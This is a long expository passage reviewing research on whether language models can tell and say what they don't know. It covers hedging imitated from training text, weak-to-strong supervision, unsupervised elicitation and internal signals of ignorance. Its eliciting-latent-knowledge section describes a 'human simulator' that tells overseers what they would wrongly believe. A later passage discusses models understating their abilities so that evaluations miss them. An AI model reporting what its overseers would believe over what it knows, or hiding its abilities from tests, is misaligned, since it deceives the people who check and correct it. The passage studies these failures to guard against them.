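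They then compared these counts with how often the same expressions appeared in answers to exam questions from many subjects by six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They ranked the expressions by frequency in a body of text and in the models' answers, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs of expressions that the rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

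For words of confidence and doubt, τ was between 0.33 and 0.53. If there were no ties, the two rankings agreed on about two thirds to three quarters of all pairs. The correlation was weaker for percentages, between 0.06 and 0.47.

The correlations fit the idea that models copy writers' habits, but they are weak evidence for it. Ulmer and colleagues say they don't know whether the models trained on these texts. Some expressions are common in nearly all English, so any fluent writer's ranking would probably resemble the one in the corpus. The correlations also don't show whether a model hedges on the questions it is likely to get wrong.

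Another of their experiments comes closer to this because it changed only the social setting. The models answered 250 trivia questions in various roles, for example as an employee speaking to a boss or a citizen at a royal audience. When addressing the monarch, they almost always expressed some uncertainty, often with both a hedge and a percentage. In a neutral setting, most of them used only one of the two or neither. The questions were the same, so the additional doubt must come from the role. The result is less surprising because the instructions told the models to play a part, but it shows that they had learned to connect deference with doubt.

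### A model trained only on Classical Chinese

Researchers can't isolate the effects of pretraining in commercial models, because developers train those models further. For *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Jiuting Chen and colleagues therefore trained a base model from scratch on Classical Chinese, the literary language of China from antiquity to the early 20th century. The model has 318 million parameters. Its training text contained 1.56 billion tokens, the characters and short strings that the model reads and predicts, and the researchers removed all Latin letters and Arabic numerals from it.

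They first tested whether the model reacted differently to real and invented history. Their measure was *perplexity*, which is based on the same penalty as pretraining. If a model gives the successive tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

This turns the average penalty into a number of equally likely options. If a text has two tokens, and the model gives one a probability of 1/2 and the other 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. The lower the probabilities the model gives to a text's tokens, the higher the text's perplexity.

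Chen and colleagues wrote 92 prompts about real events, 92 about invented ones and 92 that added something fictional to a real event. One real event was the general Huo Qubing marching out from Longxi, while an invented one had Emperor Taizong order the conquest of the Arab Empire. In one of the mixtures, the poet Su Shi passed the imperial examination of 1057, as he did, and then presented the art of flying. Average perplexity was 31.3 for real events, 74.7 for invented ones and 132.8 for the mixtures.

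The model's probabilities changed when a prompt described something that never took place. The researchers conclude that the model has learned historical facts, since each complete prompt about a real event appeared at most once in the training text. But parts of those prompts were more common. The phrase about Huo Qubing marching out from Longxi appeared 40 times, whereas the phrase about conquering the Arab Empire never appeared. Some of this change may therefore reflect familiar wording and not knowledge of what happened.

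The text it wrote showed no sign of this. Given a prompt in which the explorer Zhang Qian returns from India and presents the art of flight, it continued that the emperor was greatly pleased and rewarded him. When asked what Bitcoin was, it wrote about the jade that feudal lords presented at court.

To measure this, the researchers drew 30 to 50 outputs for each prompt and counted those with expressions such as "does not know", "have not heard" and "how could one know". They did this at seven checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. On average, such expressions appeared more than twice as often for familiar kinds of questions (8.3% of outputs) as for unfamiliar ones (3.5%).

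Chen and colleagues attribute the reversal to the courtesy formula "this foolish minister does not know". In the chronicles, a minister typically says this to a ruler just before giving a detailed and confident answer, and the model has seen many exchanges of this kind. A question about Bitcoin resembles nothing in the training text, so the model has no such formula to reproduce and makes up an answer.

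Perplexity and expressed doubt also changed differently during training. The ratio of perplexity on invented events to perplexity on real ones rose from 1.21 to 1.50, though this was measured on only three prompts of each kind. Expressed doubt on unfamiliar questions fluctuated between about 2% and 8%, with no upward trend.

The evidence for the reversal is thin. The *p*-value of 0.023 comes from comparing seven checkpoints of a single training run, which are not independent because each is a further-trained version of the one before. The researchers therefore call the effect "suggestive rather than definitive". Counting keywords is also crude. It would treat a story about a general who "does not know" that the enemy is near as the model expressing doubt, and it would miss doubt in unusual wording.

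### The same test in English and Japanese

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven older base models. Four were versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, trained on English web pages, and three were Japanese rinna models, trained on Wikipedia and other web text. The perplexity ratio in the table is the perplexity for invented events divided by the perplexity for real ones. The other columns give the share of outputs that expressed doubt.

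| Model | Parameters | Perplexity ratio | Doubt, familiar questions | Doubt, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 318 million | 2.39 | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 1.70 | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 2.09 | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 2.47 | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.56 billion | 2.51 | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| rinna Small | 110 million | 0.55 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
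| rinna Medium | 336 million | 0.78 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| rinna 1B | 1.3 billion | 1.57 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

In six of the eight models, invented events had the higher perplexity. No model expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions. Only GPT-2 XL expressed any more doubt about them, and chance could easily account for the difference (*p* = 0.33).

Chen and colleagues conclude that the conventions of the training text entirely determine how often a model expresses doubt, and that the ability to say "I don't know" does not arise from pretraining alone. Their data are too sparse to support such firm conclusions. The English test used 10 familiar and 20 unfamiliar questions, with 30 outputs per question, so GPT-2 XL's 2.7% is 8 outputs out of 300. The Japanese test used five questions of each kind, and its 0.7% is a single output. Tests with so few questions could easily have missed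 a real but modest difference.

The differences between languages fit the explanation from convention. Encyclopedia articles rarely contain hedges, and the Japanese models hardly ever hedged. But the models also differ in their training text, their size and the questions they received, and nobody varied the conventions while keeping everything else the same. An experiment could do this by training two otherwise identical models, one on the original chronicles and the other on chronicles with the ministers' courtesy formulas removed.

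### Larger base models

The largest model in the table has 1.56 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Chen and colleagues think it unlikely that larger models would behave differently, because they saw no trend towards expressing ignorance as size increased. However, the one model that showed some tendency to express ignorance was also the largest.

Experiments on larger base models have so far addressed related questions. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 with Tülu 3, a series of models that other researchers had made by training it further in stages. The further training made the model abstain on more of the unanswerable questions in most categories. The main exception was questions that lack a necessary detail, such as how much medicine to give a dog of unstated weight. The base model thus abstains less than it could.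 But nobody could answer these questions, so the comparison doesn't test whether the base model admits gaps in its own knowledge.

The opposite error has also been easier to find in models with further training. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave models logic puzzles in which every conclusion was either true or false. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, three commercial models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, and one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

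Without the additional option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the puzzles on which they had abstained. Ling and colleagues take this as evidence that the models could have answered. But guessing alone would get 50% right, so if the models guessed whenever they couldn't work out the answer, they solved only about a third of these puzzles and may have been unable to solve the rest.

To find where the habit comes from, the researchers compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 4 in four sizes, up to 31 billion parameters. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a base model to carry out requests. The unnecessary abstentions emerged through this training and were less of a problem in larger models. This suggests that assistants don't inherit all of their misplaced doubt from pretraining text. But choosing "Unknown" from a list is a different task from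 admitting ignorance of a fact, and a model could do one well and the other badly.

None of these experiments rules out the objection that writers express doubt mainly about obscure subjects, which would make imitated doubt a useful sign of a model's ignorance. The Classical Chinese result is weaker evidence against this objection than it seems, because classical authors never wrote about Bitcoin and so left no doubts about it for the model to copy. A fairer test would ask about matters the chroniclers discussed but were unsure of, such as the origins of a minor clan.

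If imitating writers' doubts is useful, current assistants show little of the benefit. According to *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), they hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The objection predicts a difference in this direction, but hedging separated wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance (an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance). Further training also shaped these assistants' wording, so the result doesn't show how much they learned from writers' doubts. Part of the problem may be that models are poor at choosing words to express doubt. In *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025) tested models on expressions of certainty and doubt in controlled stories and found their use of them limited and unreliable.

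## When the model knows more than the writer

Imitation can also make a model withhold an answer it has. Suppose a pharmacy trains a model on chats between its clerks and customers. A customer asks whether ibuprofen is safe with the blood thinner warfarin. The clerk, who has no medical training, asks about the dose, the customer's age and how long the treatment has lasted, and then writes, "I don't know, please ask the pharmacist." A model also trained on medical textbooks could answer the first message with a warning about bleeding. But if it imitates the clerks well, it asks the same questions, ignores the replies and says that it doesn't know, because training only teaches it to say so as often as the clerks do.

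### An open problem that AI has solved

The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, describes how quickly the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers grows with their size. For tables with *n* rows and columns, the method taught in school takes about *n*³ steps, so its exponent is 3. *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (Quanta Magazine, 2021) reported that mathematicians were getting closer to an exponent of 2 and left open whether they would reach it. By 2024 they had brought it down to about 2.371, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4.

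Text written before that date treats the exponent as unknown. For example, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026), which appeared on 27 October, explains a method that achieves 9/4, but at that point nobody had yet ruled out a better one.

A model trained on text up to December 2026 may have read the answer and still call the problem open. Suppose 2,000 documents in its training text discuss the exponent and only 40 were written after the proof. If a question gives no hint of the date, a model that imitates the average document calls the problem open 98% of the time. Adding today's date to the question helps if the model has learned when the documents were written.

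Knowing an answer is different from being able to work it out. OpenAI's proof shows that an AI system could find the answer when no text contained it, but the proof is 111 pages long, so it doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot could have given the answer in a short reply. A chatbot pressed for a number in early 2026 would probably have said 2, as many researchers did. Such a model didn't know the exponent, so its "I don't know" was true.

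A model's answer should depend on what it has read or worked out. If it has neither read about the proof nor found it, it should say that it doesn't know and that the problem was open when its training text was written. If it has read about the proof, it should say 9/4, no matter how many older documents call the problem open. A system that had already found the proof on 23 November should also have said 9/4, even though no mathematician knew the answer yet. It could not have learned to do this by imitating human text, because no writer knew the answer.

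### Saying what the labeller would believe

Human feedback doesn't necessarily solve this. If mathematicians had graded answers about the exponent in early 2026, they would have accepted "nobody knows" and rejected 9/4 as unfounded. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) analyses this problem using an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show after a given series of actions. If a thief is going to swap the diamond for a fake, or make the camera show a false picture, the predictor has to account for this to forecast the video correctly.

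The developers add a second part, the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on answers from people who watch the videos. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this training could produce. A *direct translator* expresses the predictor's conclusions in human language. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. If a thief fools the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

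Collecting more answers from the same people doesn't help training select the honest reporter over the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 videos and get 980 right. Both reporters match those 980 labels, but only the human simulator matches the 20 wrong ones, so training favours it. With 10,000 videos and the same error rate, 200 labels favour it. Discarding every video that might confuse people removes this advantage, but then both reporters give the same answers throughout training, so the labels provide no reason to prefer either.

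Training might still find the direct translator. The predictor has already inferred what is happening, and Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that translating that inference is the most natural way to answer. They look for a training method that guarantees this result.

Some of their proposals improve the labels. For example, someone could operate the vault, try to fool the other labellers, and then label the video knowing what happened. This would catch a reporter that copies an ordinary viewer, who may overlook the software flaw that the operator exploited. But a reporter could pass this test by checking for every flaw a human could think of, and it would still call the diamond safe after an attack based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants could teach the labellers more physics, but a model may learn some things from data far more easily than anyone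 could explain them to people.

Other proposals add a penalty based on how the reporter works internally. A penalty for complexity might favour the direct translator, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But translation gets more complex the more the predictor's concepts differ from ours, so the translator may end up more complex than the simulator. A penalty for computing time is more promising, since the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. It fails if reproducing the human reasoning needed for the training questions takes little computation.

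Some entrants in a contest for further ideas suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that could use the predictor's internal activity as a source of randomness for choosing among stories a human would find believable.

These counterexamples describe what a model might do in such a vault, and nobody has observed a model doing it. Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal as soon as they can think of one case in which it fails, so a rejected proposal may still work on real models. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at about 50%.

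*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling the model during training how good the evaluation behind each example was, then telling it in later use to meet the standard of an ideal evaluator. This could stop a model from treating a poorly informed labeller's beliefs as the best available answer. But no ideal evaluator exists to provide examples, so the model has to extrapolate, and it may settle on what people imagine an ideal evaluator would believe.

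### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this problem into an experiment by replacing the human labeller with a small language model. They first trained the small model, the supervisor, on correct answers to a task and had it label new questions. They then trained a much larger base model, the student, on these labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to estimate how well it could do, which they call the ceiling. Their measure of success was

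performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the student has closed half of the gap. A student that only copies its supervisor also gets 60% and closes none of it.

The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family, up to GPT-4 itself. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a supervisor at the level of the much older GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, but over 40% when the two models were closer in size. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

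The students did copy errors. They often agreed with the supervisor on more questions than it had answered correctly. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, a student that agrees with it on more than 70% of the questions must share some of its errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had finished one pass through the training examples.

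On the language questions, students also learned to copy the supervisor's uncertainty, because the labels were probabilities. If the supervisor gave a statement a 55% chance of being true, training pushed the student towards 55%, even if the student could have been more certain.

To counter this, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training penalty that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. For the largest student and the weakest supervisor, this raised the median recovery on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. In a few cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had trained on.

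The added term doesn't check whether the student's confidence is justified. It made results slightly worse for smaller students, which have less additional knowledge to draw on. The main results measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the students became overconfident when wrong. This kind of training could lead models that understate their knowledge to overstate it instead.

Burns and colleagues caution against concluding that the human simulator problem will shrink as models grow, even though larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. The students had not practised imitating small models, whereas pretraining on human text gives a model a lot of practice at predicting what people will say. Human errors may therefore be much easier to copy. The correct answers to many of the test questions probably appeared in some form in the pretraining text, which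 would make them easier to draw out than knowledge no human has written down. The language questions had only two possible answers and no "I don't know", so the experiment measured whether students copied mistakes and doubts, but not whether they copied admissions of ignorance.

### Doing without the weak labels

Later theoretical work agrees that more weak labels aren't enough. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a model trained on such labels may not approach the correct answers, however many labels it gets. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the supervisor also limits how well calibrated the student can be. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) therefore emphasizes checking whether the strong model already knows an answer as part of improving its supervision.

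Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without outside labels altogether. Their method has a base model label a set of statements as true or false and searches for the labels with the highest score:

score = α × Σᵢ ln *p*(label *i* | all other labels) − number of contradictions

The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests the labels all follow a single idea, such as mathematical correctness. Subtracting contradictions rules out trivial solutions, such as calling everything true. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts.

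The researchers tested the method on a task at which models are much better than people: guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time. The model reached 80% with its own labels, the same as it did with correct labels. It scored lower when the researchers put the annotators' labels in its prompt instead, so poor human labels can hide an ability the model has.

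The method only finds ideas that already stand out to the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance. More worryingly, it could find the wrong idea. Labels based on "what most people believe" could also be easy to predict from each other and rarely contradict, which would bring back the human simulator. On a test of common misconceptions, the method did as well as training on correct answers, which is some evidence against this. But people have often corrected those misconceptions in writing, so the model could have learned the corrections from its training text.

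*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods of this kind on less convenient data. All the methods did worse when something other than truth stood out in the data, and they were often overconfident on questions of value. Combining several predictors helped only partly. The paper concludes that earlier results may have been too optimistic.

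The largest reported gain comes from AI agents doing the research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that two people spent seven days tuning earlier methods for judging chatbot replies and recovered 23% of the gap, while nine Claude agents recovered 97% in five days. The supervisor and student were small models, with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, and the agents could submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another of their methods failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods in the production training of Claude Sonnet 4, it improved results by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

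### How harmful is underclaiming?

Underclaiming usually does less immediate harm than overclaiming. A customer who has to ask the pharmacist loses a few minutes, while a customer given an invented dose may take it.

This only holds when the writer or labeller admits to not knowing. People who watch a doctored video say that the diamond is safe, not that they don't know. A model that copies them gives the same false reassurance even though, unlike them, it has the information to contradict it. The result is at least as dangerous as an invented answer.

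An honest-looking "I don't know" makes it harder to judge what a model can do. A model that copies human ignorance gets the same test score as one that lacks the ability, so developers may release it without the precautions its abilities require. If they have the correct answers, they can press the model for a reply or train a copy on those answers, as Burns and colleagues did to estimate how well the model could perform. They can't do this for questions that no human can answer, which is where a model's extra knowledge would matter most.

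Mathematics is a partial exception, because someone who didn't know the answer can still check a proof. OpenAI wrote its result on the exponent in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. No comparable check exists for most of what a model might know about a medicine or a burglary.

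## Whether a model has a usable signal of its own ignorance

A model can report its own ignorance only if something inside it differs between the questions it can answer and those it can't. The ideal imitator in the birthday example has such a signal in its probabilities, and the Classical Chinese model has one in its perplexity. Real models have several such signals, but all of them also respond to things other than ignorance.

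### The probability of the next word

The signal that takes the least computation is the probability a model gives to each token of its answer. Researchers can get one number for the whole answer by averaging the training penalty, −ln *p*, over its tokens. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early Anthropic study of models with up to 52 billion parameters, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that this average partly separated right answers from wrong ones. They averaged the penalties instead of adding them because harder problems tend to need longer answers, so a sum would partly measure length.

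Token probability is misleading mainly because one answer can be phrased in many ways. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to Vänern being in Sweden, but splits it equally between "Sweden", "It's in Sweden" and "That's a Swedish lake". Each wording gets only 30%. Another model that always replies with a single word might give the wrong answer, "Norway", 60%.

Averaging can also hide a guess. If a model writes a ten-token sentence and gives the country a probability of 5% and each of the other nine tokens 99%, the average penalty is 0.31, the same as if every token had a probability of 73%.

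Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of phrasing, because the answer is a single letter. On such questions, the probabilities that Kadavath and colleagues' largest models assigned to each option closely matched how often that option was right. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell sharply, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A model may therefore be good at comparing the options and still be poor at judging whether any of them is correct.

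Later training can also distort the probabilities. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human ratings looked badly miscalibrated, but flattening all their probabilities by the same fixed amount largely corrected this on three sets of questions.

### Separating ignorance from variety of wording

Ahdritz and colleagues tested whether a model's internal activity distinguishes a missing fact from a free choice of words. To find out which of the two explained a model's uncertainty at each token, they first compared it with a larger model. For example, a Wikipedia article says that Max Born supervised the physicist Oppenheimer's doctorate. At the supervisor's first name, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA was uncertain between "Max", "Arnold" and "Albert", while a larger version was much more certain, so the smaller model was missing a fact. If both models are uncertain,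 the likely reason is that several words would fit, although the larger model may lack the fact too.

They measured uncertainty by *entropy*, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over all possible next tokens. It is 0 bits if one token is certain and 2 bits if four are equally likely. The researchers selected tokens where the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. They then trained a simple classifier on the small model's internal activity to predict whether the large model's entropy was close to zero or also between 2 and 3 bits. The small model was about equally uncertain in both cases, so the classifier couldn't succeed just by measuring that uncertainty. They also balanced the two groups by the preceding token, because almost anything can follow a full stop.

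With LLaMA models of 7 and 65 billion parameters, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.93 on new Wikipedia text, compared with 0.54 for the small model's entropy alone. Without further training, it scored 0.79 on computer code, 0.81 on proceedings of the European Parliament and 0.88 on Stack Exchange. A classifier that had only learned which Wikipedia phrases precede facts would probably have done worse on code. The test left out borderline tokens. When the researchers included them, accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75%. The classifiers also still miss too many cases in ordinary text to be practical.

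Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no larger model. They put a completed sentence, such as "Vänern is the largest lake in Norway", before the unfinished one, as though it came from a separate document. A model that lacks the fact should become more likely to name the suggested country, because only one country can be right. But many words can follow "Sweden has beautiful", so seeing "landscapes" in one document is no reason to use it in the next. The method had an AUROC of about 0.7 with the smallest LLaMA model. It failed with the Pythia family of models, and Ahdritz and colleagues suspect that these models repeat earlier text whatever the kind of uncertainty.

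Both methods only classify tokens where the model is visibly uncertain, so they miss the error when the model confidently predicts the wrong country.

### Agreement across repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, which is a good indication that it had not learned the date.

Kadavath and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each question and estimated their entropy. On trivia, entropy was lower on average for questions the model got right. But on programming tasks, entropy became a less reliable signal as models grew, because larger models wrote many different programs that all worked. Answers to a simple question can also vary without most of them being wrong. If a model is asked for a composite number up to 100 and picks whole numbers in that range at random, it will rarely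 repeat an answer, but it will be right about three quarters of the time.

A wrong answer is harder to detect when the model gives it every time, perhaps because it has learned a popular misconception. Asking again then makes the answer look more reliable. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how well models monitor their own work, cites evidence that high-certainty hallucinations occur consistently across models and tasks.

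Kadavath and colleagues also showed models one of their own answers and asked whether it was true. Seeing five of their own attempts at the question helped the models judge short answers, but helped less with long ones. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than at judging their own. This makes sense, since whatever led a model to a wrong answer can also make that answer look plausible when the model checks it.

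### Training a predictor of "do I know this?"

Developers can also train a model to predict the probability that it will answer correctly, rather than interpret an existing signal. Kadavath and colleagues called this probability P(IK), for "I know". They had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they added 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" to the training data. They then added a small extra output to the model and trained the two together to predict these labels from the question alone.

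The table shows how well the 52-billion-parameter model separated questions it usually got right from the others, measured by AUROC. Neither training set included the school mathematics problems.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Supplying the missing word in a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
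| School mathematics problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

What the model learned from trivia carried over well to arithmetic but poorly to most other tasks. Its probabilities carried over even less well. On the stories, for example, the model trained on trivia gave nearly every question a low probability.

P(IK) also changed with the information in the prompt. For a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers added a Wikipedia article about Idaho's hall of fame. On mathematics problems, good hints raised it and hints from unrelated problems lowered it, but misleading hints also raised it somewhat.

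The main confound is question difficulty. A predictor can score well by learning that questions about rodeos are hard and questions about presidents are easy, without detecting what this particular model has learned. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested a similar predictor, a classifier that uses a model's internal activity as input. The classifier kept much of its predictive power when they reduced factual questions to their names and nouns.

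### Features for familiar names

Names are a natural place to look for a more specific signal, because a model can't have learned when someone was born if its training text never mentioned them. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one in Google's Gemma 2 using a *sparse autoencoder*. This separate network breaks a model's internal activity into many components, called features, only a few of which are active at a time.

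The researchers asked the model about basketball players, films, songs and cities. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active for known names than for unknown ones, or the reverse. A feature active for 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. They chose the features whose lowest score across the four categories was highest.

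One of the resulting features responds to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another to "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*. The labels are imperfect because a model can correctly guess a city's country without having learned anything about the city, and it can recognize a name but lack the facts being tested.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the activity of these features to see whether they affect the model's answers. They replaced the model's internal activity at some point, *x*, with *x* + α*d*, where *d* is the direction that corresponds to a feature and α sets the strength. Strengthening the feature for unknown names made the smallest Gemma 2 chat model decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions, and could even make it decline a question about a famous player. Removing this feature's direction from the model made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the feature for known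 names led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

The researchers found these features in the base model, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. Pretraining had apparently produced a signal for unfamiliar names, and further training connected it to the words "I don't know".

When the researchers asked the chat model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and strengthening the features changed this only slightly.

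They also looked for features that predict mistakes in general. The best one in an earlier Gemma chat model separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on sentences that report something unknown, such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation." This suggests that such reports and the model's own upcoming mistakes have something in common inside the model.

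Anthropic found a related mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the company's account of the research, reports that Claude declines to answer by default and answers only when features for known names inhibit that default. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes an experiment in which Claude declined a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, but began to make things up when the researchers activated signals of familiarity.

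Known-name features sometimes wrongly override the default even without intervention. This is most likely when the model has seen a name often but never learned the fact in question. A familiarity feature also doesn't indicate whether what the model has learned is true. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post that repeated the steering experiment in several languages, reports that in Arabic the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, yet steering worked on this error as well.

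### What nobody could know and what this model can't work out

A model doesn't always need a signal of its own ignorance to recognize that it can't answer a question. When asked who will be president of Russia in 2080, the base version of Meta's Llama 3 names Sergei Ivanov, while the chat version replies that it doesn't know. The base model can also give this reply without further training. When prompted to continue the output of a system that never makes things up, it often outputs "I don't know" for 2080 while still naming a president for 2018.

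To do this, the model only needs to know roughly what year it is and that nobody can know the result of an election decades away. When prompted for the date its training ended, it gives 30 June 2022, which is close enough. Any well-informed person could reach the same conclusion.

A hard mathematical puzzle is different because it has an answer, and the model may have seen similar puzzles in textbooks, so its knowledge of the world suggests that the puzzle is solvable. To admit that it can't solve the puzzle, the model needs information about its own abilities or about how uncertain it is of its solution.

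*Beyond "I Don't Know"* tested whether 18 models could tell these situations apart. The researchers gave the models more than 3,500 questions and told them to answer each one, label it ambiguous or incomplete, or say that it exceeded their abilities. A question counted as exceeding a model's abilities if it had an answer and the model failed to give it, so these questions differed from model to model. The researchers scored each label from 0 to 100. To score high, a model had to find most of the relevant questions and rarely confuse them with the other kind.

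Many models were much better at finding faults in questions than at admitting their own limits. On factual questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 for faulty questions and 29 for its own limits, while the small model Qwen3-8B scored 70 and 4. Others did well at both. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored 83 and 87 on mathematics problems.

Reasoning at length before answering could make a model less likely to admit its own limits. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B solved slightly more of the mathematics problems than the non-reasoning version (80% compared with 79%), but it scored 0 for admitting its own limits, compared with 85 for the non-reasoning version. The researchers suspect that training on solvable problems leads a model to respond as though it should find a solution, and to attribute any failure to the question. The effect isn't universal, since reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score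 on factual questions from 55 to 65.

The faulty questions and the difficult ones came from different collections, so models could partly tell them apart by style. That should have made the task easier, yet the scores were still low. These models are all older than those now in use, so the scores are better evidence that a model can have one of the two skills without the other than of how good current models are at either.

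### Self-knowledge or a judgement about the question?

A model that correctly predicts it will fail may be using information about itself, or it may only have noticed that the question is hard. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes testing whether the model predicts itself better than another model can from the same outside information, as it should if it has special access to its own state.

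Kadavath and colleagues had already tried a version of this with two models of the same design and similar ability that had trained on different text. Model A alone answered 650 trivia questions correctly, and model B alone answered another 826. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only B got right. Model B's average was 48% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only A got right. Each model therefore had some information about its own knowledge, but its average P(IK) differed by only 5 to 7 percentage points depending on which model knew the answer.

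They also trained each model to predict the other's record. Model B was better than A at predicting B's successes, with an AUROC of 0.87 compared with 0.85. The two models predicted A's successes equally well.

Later research with larger models found that a model had no advantage in judging its own answers. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to judge whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions were correct. Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did. If Llama had a private signal of when it was right, it should have judged its own answers better than Qwen did, unless the signal was too weak to make up for Qwen's greater ability.

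Ashuach and colleagues argue that tests on ordinary sets of questions can fail to detect self-knowledge. The three models in their main experiment, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, got the same factual questions right or wrong about 80% of the time. Knowing which questions one model can answer is therefore enough to predict another model's results quite well. To control for this overlap, the researchers trained classifiers on all questions but tested them only on those that one model got right and the other got wrong. Each classifier used a model's internal activity after the question and before any answer.

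Across all questions, a model's own activity usually predicted whether it would answer correctly no better than another model's activity did. On the factual questions where the models differed, the model's own activity had a small but fairly consistent advantage, closing about 5% of the gap between the best other model and a perfect score. The advantage grew in the later layers, which would make sense if it came from whether the model had recalled the fact. There was no advantage in mathematics, perhaps because difficulty there depends mostly on the problem and much less on what a particular model has memorized.

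The advantage for facts is real but very small in absolute terms. The published differences imply that, for trivia questions on which the models differed, the AUROC of a model's own activity averaged only about 0.49 to 0.57 across layers, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. That average includes early layers that carry little of the signal, and larger models may have a stronger one.

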